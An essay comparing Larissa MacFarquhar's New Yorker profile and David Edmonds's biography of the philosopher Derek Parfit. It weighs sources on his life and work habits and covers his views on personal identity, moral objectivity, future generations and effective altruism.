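# Two portraits of Derek Parfit: Larissa MacFarquhar's New Yorker profile and David Edmonds's biography

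## Who was Derek Parfit, and who wrote the two portraits?

Derek Parfit (1942–2017) was an English moral philosopher who spent nearly all his working life at All Souls College, an Oxford college of research fellows with no undergraduates. His two large works, *Reasons and Persons* (1984) and *On What Matters* (two volumes in 2011, a third in 2017), deal with rationality, personal identity, future generations and whether moral claims can be true. Many philosophers count him among the most important moral thinkers of the past century, though he was little known outside universities. Most general readers learn about him from one of two portraits. The journalist Larissa MacFarquhar profiled him in "How to Be Good", in *The New Yorker* of 5 September 2011. David Edmonds, a philosopher who was also a BBC journalist for three decades, published the biography *Parfit: A Philosopher and His Mission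 to Save Morality* in 2023.

### From history to philosophy

*Derek Parfit* (Dancy, 2020), a memoir written for the British Academy by a friend and fellow philosopher, is a good independent record of Parfit's career. Dancy writes that Parfit was born in Chengdu, in western China, where his parents were medical missionaries. All four of his grandparents had been missionaries too. From Eton he won a scholarship to read history at Balliol College, Oxford, where he studied from 1961 to 1964. He thought early on of switching to philosophy, politics and economics, but the degree required logic, which he hated. In 1964 he sat the fellowship examination at All Souls as a historian and narrowly failed.

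A Harkness Fellowship then gave him two years at American universities, where he switched to philosophy. Dancy dates the change to January 1966, because Parfit wrote on a typescript of March 1967 "14 months after I changed my subject to philosophy". He began graduate work in philosophy at Balliol in January 1967, sat the All Souls examination again that autumn, this time in philosophy, and won a Prize Fellowship. He never finished a graduate degree, so he had no philosophy degree, but his first article, "Personal Identity", made him internationally known when it came out in January 1971.

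In 1981, All Souls declined to give Parfit a permanent post until he had published a book. *Reasons and Persons* was published on 12 April 1984, according to the University of Oxford's *The Man from All Souls*. The college then gave him a permanent post, a Senior Research Fellowship.

Parfit's second work, *On What Matters*, grew out of his replies to critics of the first, *Reasons and Persons*. In the 1990s Dancy was editing a volume of essays on *Reasons and Persons*, and Parfit began writing a reply to each contributor. The replies outgrew one volume, then looked likely to fill three, until Parfit withdrew them and the essays appeared without them in 1997. One aim of *On What Matters* was to show that three rival theories of right and wrong agree once each is put in its best form. Consequentialists judge acts, or in this version general principles, by how good their outcomes are. Kantians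 ask which principles everyone could rationally will to be universal laws, and contractualists ask which principles no one could reasonably reject. Parfit argued that the same principles pass all three tests, and he compared the theories' defenders to climbers on different sides of one mountain. The other aim was to show that morality is objective.

He died on 2 January 2017, hours after sending editors a last paper on future people.

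### One brain, two bodies

Both portraits rely on Parfit's theory of what a person is, which is quickest to explain through a case he adopted from the philosopher David Wiggins. MacFarquhar tells a version of it in a passage reprinted by the Buddhist magazine Tricycle (2011). You are one of identical triplets. An accident fatally injures your body and your brothers' brains. Surgeons divide your brain and successfully transplant one half into each brother's body. Two people wake up, and each has your character, seems to remember your life and is sure that he is you. MacFarquhar adds that the premise is less far-fetched than it sounds, because surgeons have already divided living brains and produced two separate streams of consciousness.

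*Parfit*, a review of the biography in the London Review of Books, calls the original person A and the two survivors B and C. A could be both of them, one of them or neither. If A is both, then B and C are the same person, because identity is transitive. But B and C are plainly two people, who can sit in different rooms and argue. If A is only B, the choice is arbitrary, because every ground for choosing B is an equally good ground for choosing C. That leaves the answer that A is neither, and has died. Yet if C's half of the brain had failed, it would be natural to say that A had survived as B, and B is no different when the other operation works. As MacFarquhar puts it, one person's death could hardly settle another person's identity.

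Parfit avoided this problem in his 1971 article by holding that A survives as two different people without being either of them. A is linked to each survivor by psychological continuity, a chain of memories, intentions and character traits running from one time to the next, and Parfit thought this link contains everything worth wanting in survival. Ordinarily the chain leads to exactly one future person, so people suppose that identity is what they care about. When a brain is divided, the chain leads to two people, and there is continuity without identity. Identity is also all or nothing, while the psychological connections that make up the chain can be stronger or weaker.

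On this view, no further fact, such as the existence of a soul, makes a future person me. The London Review of Books reviewer objects that many secular philosophers deny souls as firmly as Parfit did and still reject his theory, because they take human beings to be animals of a certain kind rather than connected mental activity in a brain. The objection has force against his account of what people are, but less against his claim about what matters, because someone who thinks that A was an animal and died with the injured body can still ask whether A, told of the operation beforehand, should dread it as much as ordinary death.

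The practical consequences drew Parfit to the subject. If my link to my later self weakens over time, it may not be irrational for me to care less about that self. Dancy gives the example from *Reasons and Persons* of a teenager who takes up smoking. People would usually call the teenager irrational. Parfit thought that this criticism might fail, and that a moral one was better, because the older smoker is more like another person, whom the teenager is treating badly. He also found the theory consoling, since it made him less concerned about his own death and more concerned about other people.

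MacFarquhar brings out this selfless side. In the passages that Tricycle quotes, she reports Parfit's delight on learning that the Buddha had reached a similar view, and adds that novice monks at a monastery in Tibet were chanting *Reasons and Persons* along with their sutras. Edmonds links the theory's neglect of the body to the way Parfit treated his own body, which a friend compared to a golf cart for moving his mind between cities. The London Review of Books review calls the connection striking but rightly notes that it has no bearing on whether the theory is true.

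### If nothing is objectively right

Moral objectivity is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone feels or believes about them. Parfit's main opponents were subjectivists, who hold that what people have reason to do depends on what they want. In his Prospect article *Reason and romance* (2014), Edmonds explained the dispute with an example from Bernard Williams, for years Britain's leading moral philosopher. A man treats his wife terribly and does not care. Williams was willing to call the husband nasty and brutish, but thought that if nothing could motivate him to change, he had no reason to. Parfit insisted that he did have a reason. Kitcher (2012), in *The Lure of the Peak*, picks out a simpler example from *On What Matters*, where Parfit argues that the awfulness of agony gives anyone an objective reason to avoid it.

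Dancy explains how Parfit got from here to the meaning of life. If subjectivism is true, people still care about things, often passionately, but they cannot care about the wrong things or fail to care about the right ones, because there is nothing for them to get right. Things matter only in the sense that people care about them, and nothing really matters. Parfit had long feared that this followed from the views of R. M. Hare, one of his teachers, who took moral judgements to be prescriptions rather than statements of fact.

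A subjectivist can reject the last step. If "really matters" means "matters objectively", the conclusion follows, but it is no longer obvious why it should frighten anyone. Many of Parfit's opponents think that a morality that depends on human beings has enough authority, and the London Review of Books reviewer complains that Parfit could not take this view seriously.

In his opening pages, quoted in the Dublin Review of Books' *Up Mount Improbable* (2023), Edmonds writes that Parfit believed all lives would be meaningless if morality were not objective, and that his own would have been futile if he failed to *show* that it was. *Imperfect Parfit*, a review in *The Philosophers' Magazine*, reports that he told a colleague his life would in that case have "been wasted". The second belief does not follow from the first. Phillips (2024), in *Parfit*, objects to Edmonds's subtitle on the grounds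 that morality in this sense did not need saving, because if there are objective moral truths, they were true before Parfit defended them and would have stayed true had he failed.

When Edmonds visited him for the Prospect article, Parfit argued that people who doubt the objectivity of ethics are less likely to behave well. Edmonds replied with research by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, which suggests that professors of ethics set themselves higher standards of charity than other people do but give no more. Parfit conceded that this was an empirical matter, but said he would be surprised if subjectivism did not weaken at least some people's convictions. He also said that disagreement worried him more than it worries most philosophers, which helps to explain why he spent so many years trying to reconcile the rival theories.

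### The profile

MacFarquhar's editor, Henry Finder, suggested that she profile Parfit, she told the economist Tyler Cowen in December 2018 in *Larissa MacFarquhar on Getting Inside Someone's Head*, an episode of Conversations with Tyler. She had owned *Reasons and Persons* for years without reading it and did not know that a second book was coming. That book, *On What Matters*, was the occasion for the profile. Its first two volumes came out in May 2011, according to the London Review of Books' *On What Matters*, amid extraordinary expectations. The philosopher Peter Singer had called it the most significant work in ethics since Henry Sidgwick's Victorian classic *The Methods of Ethics*, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *On What Matters volumes 1 and 2*. The profile appeared about four months after the book, in the New Yorker's "Annals of Ideas" section.

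MacFarquhar says she wants to give readers a sense of what it is like inside another person's head. She told Conversations with Tyler that she has come to avoid describing what people look like because description leaves the reader outside, looking at them. She records her main interviews to catch the exact and slightly odd way people put things. She likes to imagine that she introduces the subject and then leaves the room, but admits that this is a fantasy, since any profile is "very much inflected by my view of the person". Except for politicians, she chooses people whose work she admires, so her profile of Parfit is unlikely to be hostile.

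When David V. Johnson asked MacFarquhar in *Boston Review* what Parfit's life could add to his books, she pointed to his religious background. His parents had belonged to the Oxford Group, a Christian society with very strict moral standards. It seemed significant to her that their atheist son believed moral principles exist independently of human thought, much as a believer thinks that God exists. According to a passage of the profile quoted in Leiter Reports' *Parfit Profiled* (2011), Parfit wanted to be a monk at seven. At eight he decided that a good God would not send people to Hell, so his teachers were wrong about God's goodness and must be wrong about God's existence as well. MacFarquhar calls the argument flawed but convincing. It is flawed because a God might exist and not be good. The parallel between religion and moral objectivity is suggestive, but it is her interpretation, and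 plenty of philosophers without missionary parents have also believed in objective moral principles.

MacFarquhar interviewed Parfit in person. She told Johnson that Parfit burst into tears during their first conversation, though they weren't discussing anything she would have called personal. When she asked him about it later, she learned that the idea of suffering had upset him. She thought this worth telling because readers tend to assume that utilitarians are cold. Her description of Parfit as a utilitarian is loose. Consequentialism is the only moral theory that plays a large part in *Reasons and Persons*, but by 2011 he was arguing that its best version coincides with two of its rivals.

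By then she was writing *Strangers Drowning* (2015), a book about people who live by a very demanding sense of duty, including donors who gave a kidney to a stranger and a couple who adopted twenty children. She had started from an essay by the philosopher Susan Wolf, who argued that a perfectly moral life would not be a good one to live. MacFarquhar was inclined to disagree. She told Johnson that none of the people in her book was doing anything as impossible for the average person as what Parfit does.

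### The biography

Edmonds knew Parfit far longer. As a postgraduate in the 1980s, he sat in on the All Souls seminar that students called "Star Wars", in which Parfit debated Amartya Sen, Ronald Dworkin and G. A. Cohen. Parfit supervised his dissertation on future people for the BPhil, Oxford's graduate degree in philosophy. Janet Radcliffe Richards, the philosopher Parfit later married, supervised Edmonds's doctorate. Edmonds told Ben Yeoh in the podcast interview *David Edmonds* (2023) that nobody else had studied under both. He already knew many of the people he needed to interview, and he had diaries that Parfit kept at ten and eleven.

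Such closeness gives Edmonds information, but it also makes him somewhat partial and dependent on other people's memories. The Dublin Review of Books calls his portrait "robustly sympathetic". The philosopher Jeff McMahan, one of his witnesses, has since checked his own notes and found that the book gives the wrong length for a meeting he had with Parfit. He corrects the mistake in *Derek Parfit as I Knew Him* and takes the blame for it. The mistake does the book little harm, but few other witnesses will have had notes to check.

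Princeton University Press presents Edmonds's book as the first biography of Parfit. The London Review of Books reviewer counts perhaps six of its 23 chapters as dealing with Parfit's ideas, some of them only in part. The first half is chronological and the second is thematic, which Phillips thinks reflects the two halves of Parfit's life. There were fewer events to narrate after Parfit settled at All Souls.

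The question that links the book's two halves is how Parfit turned, in Edmonds's words, "from a precocious and outgoing history student into a monastically inclined philosopher". Edmonds had not planned the book around it. He told Yeoh that the first half came as a complete surprise, and he put the resulting story down to luck. As a young man, Parfit had edited *Isis*, a leading Oxford student magazine, and seemed headed for public life. His closest friend at Eton, Edward Mortimer, had been ready to see him become prime minister, "but not a reclusive Oxford philosopher".

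Edmonds at first suspected that Parfit was autistic. Nobody who had known Parfit when he was young raised the idea unprompted, and many dismissed it with scorn. As Phillips understands the last chapter, Edmonds concludes that Parfit may always have had autistic tendencies and largely masked them early on, but that he also chose to give up most other goods in life for philosophy. Only sufficiently valuable work could justify that choice, which Edmonds calls Parfit's gamble.

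## What do the portraits say about how he worked?

### Three promised books

The longest chapter of Edmonds's biography covers what he calls the "Parfit Scandal", when All Souls nearly lost Parfit because he had not written a book. The Dublin Review of Books finds it odd that Edmonds leaves Dancy's memoir out of his bibliography. The omission, and Dancy's use of the college's own file on Parfit, suggest that the two accounts of the dispute are largely independent, which helps anyone checking the story.

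In 1967 Parfit won a Prize Fellowship, which lasted seven years at most. After that a fellow had to apply for a Research Fellowship and later for a Senior Research Fellowship, and had to show significant achievement each time. Parfit applied for the Research Fellowship in October 1973 and promised three books. In one he would ask whether personal identity matters as much as people suppose, and whether it is specially rational to care about one's own future. In another he would bring the different kinds of reasons for action into a single account. In the last he would ask about societies what he had asked about individuals in the other two. In 1975 he reported that he was stuck and was considering a book called *Future Generations*.

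None of the three had appeared by 1980, when he applied for a Senior Research Fellowship to start the following year. Many at the college were reluctant, and All Souls eventually extended his existing fellowship to 1984. The college encouraged him but warned that he would have to leave if he hadn't published a substantial enough book by then. *Reasons and Persons* appeared in April 1984, and he applied again a month later and got the post. The Dublin Review of Books, retelling Edmonds, gives him two more years rather than three. That may be the time he had to write the book rather than the length of the extension, but Dancy's account is safer on the dates.

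*Imperfect Parfit*, by Daniel Kodsi and John Maier, says that Edmonds considers the conditions All Souls set for Parfit quite unwarranted. His view has some support. McMahan once found a sheet of paper on which Parfit had typed out praise from philosophers as eminent as John Rawls and Bernard Williams, most of it from letters that All Souls had requested. The fellows therefore had excellent evidence that his work was good, but very little that he would finish any of it. Stephen Mulhall, who reviewed the biography in the London Review of Books, thinks they were reasonable to want a more substantial record before freeing someone from ordinary academic duties for life, and he points out that they gave Parfit extra time to produce one.

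Kodsi and Maier add that without the ultimatum Parfit might never have published the book. That doesn't show the ultimatum was fair, since an unfair decision can still turn out well. The 1973 application is better evidence on fairness. It shows that the college was holding Parfit to a promise he had made, so "scandal" is too strong a word.

The deadline was hard on him. *Imperfect Parfit*, drawing on Edmonds, reports that his hair turned white, that he feared he had damaged his brain, and that a week before submission the words were swimming on the page. McMahan and his wife were living in the college that week, having come from Cambridge at Parfit's request to do whatever he needed. One of McMahan's jobs was to search the heaps of loose paper in Parfit's study for works the book should cite. Friends, above all the philosopher Susan Hurley, made some of the last editorial decisions. The first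 edition still had many small errors in its type and footnotes, and polished passages sat beside hurried additions. Edmonds recognises that Parfit's perfectionism often made his books worse.

### Drafts and comments

Before *Reasons and Persons* went to press, Parfit sent a nearly final draft to philosophers around the world, more than a hundred by Dancy's estimate. He told them they had no duty to read it but he would be grateful for suggestions. He later thanked 56 people for comments. McMahan says that on some of the returned manuscripts Parfit had written that he had left an extra-wide margin for the reader's notes. McMahan suspects, though he cannot confirm it, that philosophers' habit of sending drafts to strangers began with Parfit. Phillips says the method depended on Parfit's elevated status. That is true of *On What Matters*, but McMahan remembers Parfit using it very early in his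 career.

Parfit gave others at least as much help as he asked for. Dancy writes that Parfit's comments on a paper often arrived within a few days and were as long as the paper or longer. Evidence from Parfit's lifetime supports this. In a 1982 book, which McMahan quotes, the philosopher Samuel Scheffler thanked Parfit for written comments almost as long as the draft itself. When Paul Linton, a student, brought a disappointing draft of his first proper philosophy paper to office hours, Parfit spent more than two hours teaching him how to write one. Parfit's meeting with McMahan at Princeton lasted twelve hours, from 11 a.m. to 11 p.m. (McMahan has corrected Edmonds's figure of fourteen), though Parfit was no longer officially his supervisor. Thomas Kelly (2025), in *Some Philosophical Questions Are Sublime*, recalls that Parfit would discuss philosophy just as keenly with the office staff.

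This generosity could be hard to live with. Phillips quotes Edmonds's story of Sophia Moreau, who had been stuck on a problem with Parfit one afternoon. Her phone rang at three the next morning, and because she had family overseas, she answered it expecting terrible news. Without greeting her or giving his name, Parfit began with "About the problem on page 5", explained his solution and hung up. In another story, Larry Temkin, a close friend and fellow philosopher, was about to send a thousand-page book to press when Parfit emailed him comments on every page. Temkin told him that enough was enough, and answered "I want my book to be done" when Parfit asked whether he didn't want it to be as good as it could be.

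Kodsi and Maier suggest that Parfit could not imagine other people wanting something different from their books. His friends' accounts give this some support. Dancy used to take the train from Reading to Oxford to discuss Parfit's drafts, but he gradually withdrew, partly because he could not keep up and partly because Parfit went over the same material again and again. Dancy now greatly regrets withdrawing. Radcliffe Richards writes that she and Parfit agreed fairly early to do their philosophy separately, because discussions with him had no natural end and would have filled their whole lives. Kodsi and Maier also call Scheffler a victim as well as a beneficiary of Parfit's standards, but Scheffler expresses only gratitude in his acknowledgement.

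The witnesses disagree more about how Parfit took criticism of his own work. McMahan never saw any defensiveness in him. But the Dublin Review of Books finds in the biography a man who became less open to dissent with age, and Kodsi and Maier describe him answering questions from a stock of prepared defences. McMahan is a friendly witness, whose obituary, *Derek Parfit (1942-2017)*, calls Parfit "endearingly eccentric and even saintly". But he saw a great deal of Parfit in the last ten years of Parfit's life, so he is not just remembering a more open younger man.

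One of McMahan's stories may explain the difference. He once wrote critical comments for a conference on Parfit's work, and Parfit replied that they disagreed less than McMahan thought. McMahan takes this as a gentle way of saying he had misunderstood, but someone less fond of Parfit could take it as a refusal to let a disagreement stand. Dancy gives an example from a 1997 paper. Some philosophers hold that the reasons for which people act are psychological states, such as beliefs and desires, while others hold that they are facts, such as the fact that something is too expensive. Parfit maintained that both accounts are right, which Dancy finds very implausible.

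Dancy and McMahan are not entirely independent checks on Edmonds. Dancy's memoir is also the first chapter of *Derek Parfit: His Life and Thought* (2025), which McMahan edited, and McMahan was one of Edmonds's sources. But the contributors do not always agree. McMahan remembers Parfit as scrupulous about crediting other people's ideas, but notes that Temkin's chapter reports a conflicting experience.

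### Twenty-seven years to the next book

Once Parfit had a permanent post, the college could no longer use a deadline to pressure him, and his next book did not appear until 2011. Dancy has seen letters in which Parfit sought a contract from Oxford University Press. In 1996 he offered five books, the last of which, *Truth, Evil and the Sublime*, he described as too remote to talk about. One of the five was already titled *On What Matters*, but its main subjects were to be distributive justice and future generations. By 2003 he was concentrating on two books, neither with that title. His 1973 application to All Souls had shown a similar pattern.

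His subject changed as well. In *Reasons and Persons*, Immanuel Kant appears mainly as an example, in a discussion of whether he could have been born to different parents, and the book refers twice to the contractualist T. M. Scanlon. Both philosophers are central to the later *On What Matters*, where Parfit tries to reconcile their theories. Judging by the books, Parfit came to Kant's ethics well after he had made his name.

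Parfit was as exacting about the look of his books as about their arguments. *Imperfect Parfit*, drawing on the biography, reports that he fretted over typeface and spacing and often burst into tears in meetings with his publisher. When the colours on the cover of *On What Matters* came out slightly wrong, he demanded that the press pulp the print run and offered to pay for a new one. The University of Oxford's article on the biography says that he drove the editorial team to complain. Dancy mentions none of this, although he saw some of the correspondence. The stories come from Edmonds's research, which included an interview with one of the editors.

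### Symbols and the back room

MacFarquhar was more interested in what Parfit's thinking was like from the inside. A blog post about her profile, *Parfit, carpet knight* (2011), quotes her account of how he pictured his thinking self as a government minister at a large desk. The minister wrote a question on a piece of paper, put it in the out-tray, and twiddled his thumbs while civil servants in a back room worked furiously and sent back the answer. To others, Parfit's thinking could look more strenuous. At the first of his seminars that McMahan attended, in 1978, Parfit writhed in his chair as he wrestled with the arguments.

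The same post quotes MacFarquhar on Parfit's trouble with symbols. He could not read music and was poor at mathematics, and he guessed that the two were connected. Dancy reports that Parfit confessed to him, "or perhaps boasted", of a sort of blindness to symbols. Edmonds's book describes it as a phobia. These three reports agree, but all rely on what Parfit said about himself. The best independent evidence, Edmonds's finding that Parfit was not bad at mathematics at Eton, suggests otherwise. He may have been more afraid of symbols than unable to use them.

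Whatever the cause, it affected his work. He asked people to explain technical results about population ethics to him in plain English. *Parfit, carpet knight* complains that many arguments in *Reasons and Persons* would be shorter and far clearer with a few x's and y's. Kodsi and Maier think that he cut himself off from some of the most powerful tools in modern philosophy and from the work that relies on them. Dancy is milder, noting that Parfit, who had come late to the subject, learned what he needed for the problems that interested him and did not worry about the rest.

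### Saving time and taking photographs

Parfit got up just before lunch and worked into the small hours, with a break for dinner. Dancy remembers that he always wore a white shirt, dark trousers and a red tie. Edmonds adds that he ate muesli and yoghurt for breakfast every day, and carrots, cheese, lettuce and celery for dinner. Mulhall thinks Parfit chose such habits consciously, to get as much philosophy as possible out of each day. Kodsi and Maier doubt that the habits served any such purpose. They remark that no important work of philosophy has gone unwritten because its author failed to work on it while brushing his teeth. They think he could not control how he spent his time and energy.

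His photography doesn't fit well with the idea that he was simply being efficient. Dancy says that after a day of philosophy he regularly worked on his pictures from 11 p.m. to 1 a.m. Radcliffe Richards called her chapter in McMahan's collection "My Lovely Duomaniac". Nearly all the pictures show buildings in Venice or St Petersburg. He had people and every trace of the twentieth century removed, and he altered the shapes of the buildings to make them more pleasing. He used only the most advanced technicians, who might charge £1,000 for a single print, and it could take several prints to satisfy him. He used to say that he took visiting posts at American universities mainly to pay for this.

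MacFarquhar reports that Parfit disliked overhead light, including the midday sun. The Dublin Review of Books describes the pictures in Edmonds's book as taken at dawn or dusk, which supports her account. The philosopher Frances Kamm suggested to Dancy that Parfit took photographs because he thought he lacked visual memory. Parfit himself explained that he had no artistic talent but could recognise a good picture, so he took thousands and chose the best to retouch.

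A museum in St Petersburg has shown interest in exhibiting Parfit's photographs if someone can explain how they relate to his philosophy. Dancy says that this has proved very hard, and the Dublin Review of Books agrees with Edmonds that any connection is tenuous. But Parfit did revise pictures and manuscripts in the same way, repeatedly and with expert help. He could also lose interest in them once they were finished. Temkin once admired a photograph of Oxford's Radcliffe Camera on which Parfit had spent thousands of pounds. On a later visit to America, Parfit gave it to him, crumpled from the bottom of his suitcase. According to Kodsi and Maier, he likewise never mentioned the appearance of *On What Matters* again after the final version came out.

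### Three explanations

Edmonds first suspected autism, and then, according to Phillips, considered whether the cause was the pills and alcohol that Parfit took to get to sleep. His final account combines masked traits with a deliberate choice. The University of Oxford's article reports a firmer conclusion, that Parfit was probably autistic. *Imperfect Parfit* quotes Edmonds's view that at All Souls Parfit "was no longer required to be what he was not".

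Radcliffe Richards supports part of this. Daily Nous' *An Affectionate but Clear-Eyed Close-Up of Parfit* (2025) introduces an extract from her chapter in which she describes recognising signs of some kind of autism in Parfit, and says that this helped her understand him and their relationship. But she met him only after he had finished *Reasons and Persons*, so she cannot say from her own experience whether he was masking anything at Eton. The school friends who dismissed the idea were remembering a much younger man. Their evidence and hers can both be accurate, which is consistent with Edmonds's final account but does not prove it.

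The choice is harder to date. Mulhall thinks that the emergency routine of 1981–84 hardened into a way of life. Kodsi and Maier report that Edmonds sees Parfit's behaviour becoming more extreme from around the time of the permanent post. But the Dublin Review of Books describes his life as growing fixed and ascetic from the early 1970s, and the college file shows him stuck in 1975. He was also already drinking vodka to get to sleep by the time of the 1978 seminar, where McMahan remembers a vodka bottle that turned out to be one of Parfit's many empties, filled with water. The dispute with the college probably sped up a change that had begun years earlier, and a gradual narrowing fits these dates better than a single decision.

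Parfit's own explanation was that he had become what psychiatrists call institutionalised, so that living in an institution felt much more normal to him than living in a family. MacFarquhar reports this in a passage quoted in *Parfit, carpet knight*. McMahan writes that Parfit spent his childhood almost continuously at boarding schools. The University of Oxford's article says he boarded during the week even at the Dragon School, a short walk from home, though Dancy describes him as a day boy there. Institutional life cannot be the whole explanation, because at Eton he was outgoing and popular. Unlike Eton, All Souls let him organise nearly all his time around his work.

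## What do they say about future generations and effective altruism?

Edmonds, who wrote his own dissertation on future people, gives the subject a prominent place in the biography. MacFarquhar's profile is less helpful here, since the passages that Tricycle and other commentators quote from it concern the self, God and the way Parfit thought. It also appeared too early to cover his part in effective altruism, the movement that uses evidence and argument to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. Edmonds dates Parfit's direct involvement from about 2014, three years after the profile.

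### A policy that is worse for no one

Parfit's best-known puzzle about future people is the non-identity problem. In his last paper, *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* (2017), he imagines a large community choosing between two energy policies. The cheaper one adds to global warming, which several centuries later causes floods, droughts and heat waves that greatly lower many people's quality of life and kill many of them. Choosing it looks plainly wrong, and the natural explanation is that it harms those people.

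Parfit argued that a cheaper energy policy that leads to floods centuries later is not worse for the flood victims, provided their lives are worth living. Each person grows from a particular egg and sperm. If your parents' lives had gone even slightly differently before they conceived you, they would probably have had another child instead. An energy policy changes the details of millions of lives, and these changes spread, so after a few centuries the cheaper and more expensive policies lead to entirely different sets of people. The flood victims would therefore never have existed under the more expensive policy.

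On the principle that an act cannot be wrong if it is worse for no one, choosing the cheaper policy cannot be wrong. Parfit thought this conclusion clearly false, so he rejected the principle.

He used two smaller cases to rule out other solutions. Sarah knows that any child she has will die of a disease at forty, after a life well worth living. Most people think it is permissible for her to have one. Clare will also have a child who dies at forty if she conceives now, but if she waits two months she will have a different child, who will live to eighty. Most people think Clare should wait. Some philosophers say this is because conceiving now would violate her child's rights or harm the child in some special sense. But Clare would treat her child exactly as Sarah treats hers, and Sarah does nothing wrong, so the objection to Clare conceiving now is that she could have the other child instead.

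Some philosophers keep the principle anyway. Parfit discusses David Boonin, who compares acts like Clare's to not giving a small sum that would save a distant child's life, which most people think is permissible. But even Boonin finds it hard to call an energy policy permissible if it will kill tens of thousands of people. Others take a middle view, on which we have some reason to avoid such effects, but a weaker one than if the victims would otherwise have lived better lives. Parfit himself saw no moral difference between the two cases.

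### Is the problem new?

Edmonds is in awe of the non-identity problem because new problems are so rare in philosophy. Mulhall, in the London Review of Books, grants that it is a fascinating paradox but doubts that it is radically new. He thinks it relies on the familiar fact that any of us might never have been born, which would not surprise a reader of Kierkegaard or Heidegger, let alone of Christian theology.

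Parfit didn't discover the contingency of birth, but someone can know that they might never have existed without seeing that an ordinary public policy settles who will exist, or that this undermines a common account of why the policy is wrong. Mulhall himself says that the puzzle puts intolerable pressure on that account. Adams (1989) strongly disagreed with the arguments in *Reasons and Persons* for a more impersonal morality, but still credited the book with making readers think about issues in a new way. Chappell (2021), in *Parfit's Ethics*, describes population ethics as a new subfield built largely on Parfit's insights. Chappell is an admirer, but a whole subfield would be unlikely to grow out of something everybody already knew.

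Mulhall also argues that people could already see the principle was inadequate. Desecrating a grave is wrong, he says, although the dead person no longer exists, and the relatives are upset because it is wrong rather than the other way round. This example is less clear-cut than Parfit's, because the dead person once existed and may have cared about the grave, so someone who thinks that every wrong has a victim can still point to one. Mulhall also suggests that we could think of the cheaper energy policy as harming humanity rather than particular people. This is closer to Parfit's view than Mulhall allows, since Parfit proposed in 1984 that if the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if those who live have a lower quality of life.

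Mulhall calls Parfit's search for a replacement principle fruitless, but Parfit came to think he had found one. He decided his 1984 proposal had been a mistake, because many people reject principles about well-being that don't appeal to effects on particular people. In one of his last talks, to an effective altruism conference in Oxford, Parfit gave a simpler answer, that being brought into existence can be good for someone even though never existing would not have been worse for them. Clare's first child would therefore benefit, but less than her second child would have. The cheaper energy policy is likewise *less good for people* without being *worse for* anyone.

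### How many people?

If existence is a benefit, however, creating more people would seem to make the world better. Parfit had already seen that this could lead to what he named the repugnant conclusion, that an enormous population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one with much better lives. Suppose that ten billion people each have a life worth 100 units of well-being, a thousand billion units in all. Two thousand billion people whose lives are worth one unit each would have twice as much in total, so theirs would be the better world if more well-being is always better.

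The problem also arises for people who don't add up well-being. If we start again with ten billion people at 100, adding ten billion others at 50 who harm nobody does not seem to make things worse. Moving everyone to 80 then seems to be an improvement, because it raises the total and removes the inequality. Repeating the two steps often enough leads to a vast population with lives barely worth living, although no single step seems to be a mistake.

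In Prospect's *Mr Morality* (2023), Julian Baggini explains the Repugnant Conclusion by saying that 30 billion barely happy people would probably be preferable to today's 8 billion. By simple arithmetic, that holds only if a barely happy life contains more than about a quarter of the happiness of an average life now, though Baggini adds that one could always add more people. More importantly, he misleads by writing as if Parfit thought we had to accept that more happiness is always better, when Parfit was looking for a way to deny the conclusion. In April 2015 Parfit gave a lecture at Harvard with a title that began "Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?" (Harvard Philosophy Department announcement, 2015). In his last, unfinished paper, he said that we could avoid it.

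### Peace, near-extinction and extinction

Philosophy Now's *What's The Worst That Could Happen* quotes a passage near the end of *Reasons and Persons* in which Parfit compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. The EA Forum's entry on him explains that everybody ranks these in that order, from best to worst, but most people think the largest gap is between peace and the war that kills 99%. Parfit thought the gap between killing 99% and killing everyone was much larger, because extinction would also prevent every later generation, and civilisation, only a few thousand years old, might otherwise have lasted another billion years.

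Parfit gave two reasons for caring about this. One is the happiness of all those people. The other is that the highest achievements in science, art and moral progress probably lie in the future. Because of this second reason, someone who rejects the repugnant conclusion, or who isn't a utilitarian at all, can still agree with him.

How much worse extinction would be than a war that killed 99% of people depends on what happens to the survivors. If every later generation were also a hundredth of its expected size, the war would destroy 99% of the future too, and extinction would no longer be uniquely bad. Alexandrie and Eden (2025), in *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, use standard population models to challenge Parfit's comparison. His claim is much stronger if the population eventually recovers.

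Edmonds replaces Parfit's war that kills 99% of people with one that kills 7.5 billion. In 1984 the world had a little under five billion people, so Parfit's war would have left nearly 50 million alive. About eight billion people were alive when the biography came out, so Edmonds's war leaves roughly 500 million, or 6%. The argument still works, since recovery is easier to imagine with more survivors. But the percentage is clearer, because the world population was about 7.5 billion when Parfit died, and a reader with that number in mind could think Edmonds was comparing one extinction with another.

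### The grandfather of effective altruism

Edmonds calls Peter Singer the intellectual father of effective altruism and Parfit its grandfather. Singer had argued that failing to give to effective charities is like leaving a child to drown in a shallow pond to save your shoes. Toby Ord and William MacAskill, two young philosophers in Oxford, found this argument compelling and started Giving What We Can in 2009. Its members pledged at least 10% of their income to fight poverty in the developing world. Singer was among the first 23 people to sign, according to Philanthropy Impact's *Academic leads 'giving revolution' by pledging £1m of future earnings to charity*. The University of Oxford (2022) reported that the group had more than 7,000 members.

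Parfit's influence came at first through his book, *Reasons and Persons*. Edmonds reports a joke among members that anyone who worked for Giving What We Can had to own it, and says that some had one copy for home and another for the office. Parfit also had an indirect influence through Singer, whom Edmonds described to Yeoh as in a way Parfit's disciple.

When the organisers asked Parfit to sign, he quibbled. He wanted members to make a promise rather than a pledge, for reasons that neither the organisers nor Edmonds ever worked out. He disliked the name "Giving What We Can", because people could obviously give more than 10%. He also objected to "giving" because it implied that well-off people had a right to their money, when they had merely been lucky in where they were born. His conference talk in Oxford confirms this part of Edmonds's account. He said there that our wealth is legally ours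 but that the poorest people have much stronger moral claims to some of it, so we ought to *transfer* it.

Parfit objected most strongly to the sole focus on poverty. He wanted members to be able to give some of their money to protect future people, for example from nuclear war or pandemics. Edmonds says that Parfit signed the pledge in 2014, after wrangling over the wording, and that the organisers rewrote it. An archived web page, *Giving What We Can*, lists Parfit among the signatories.

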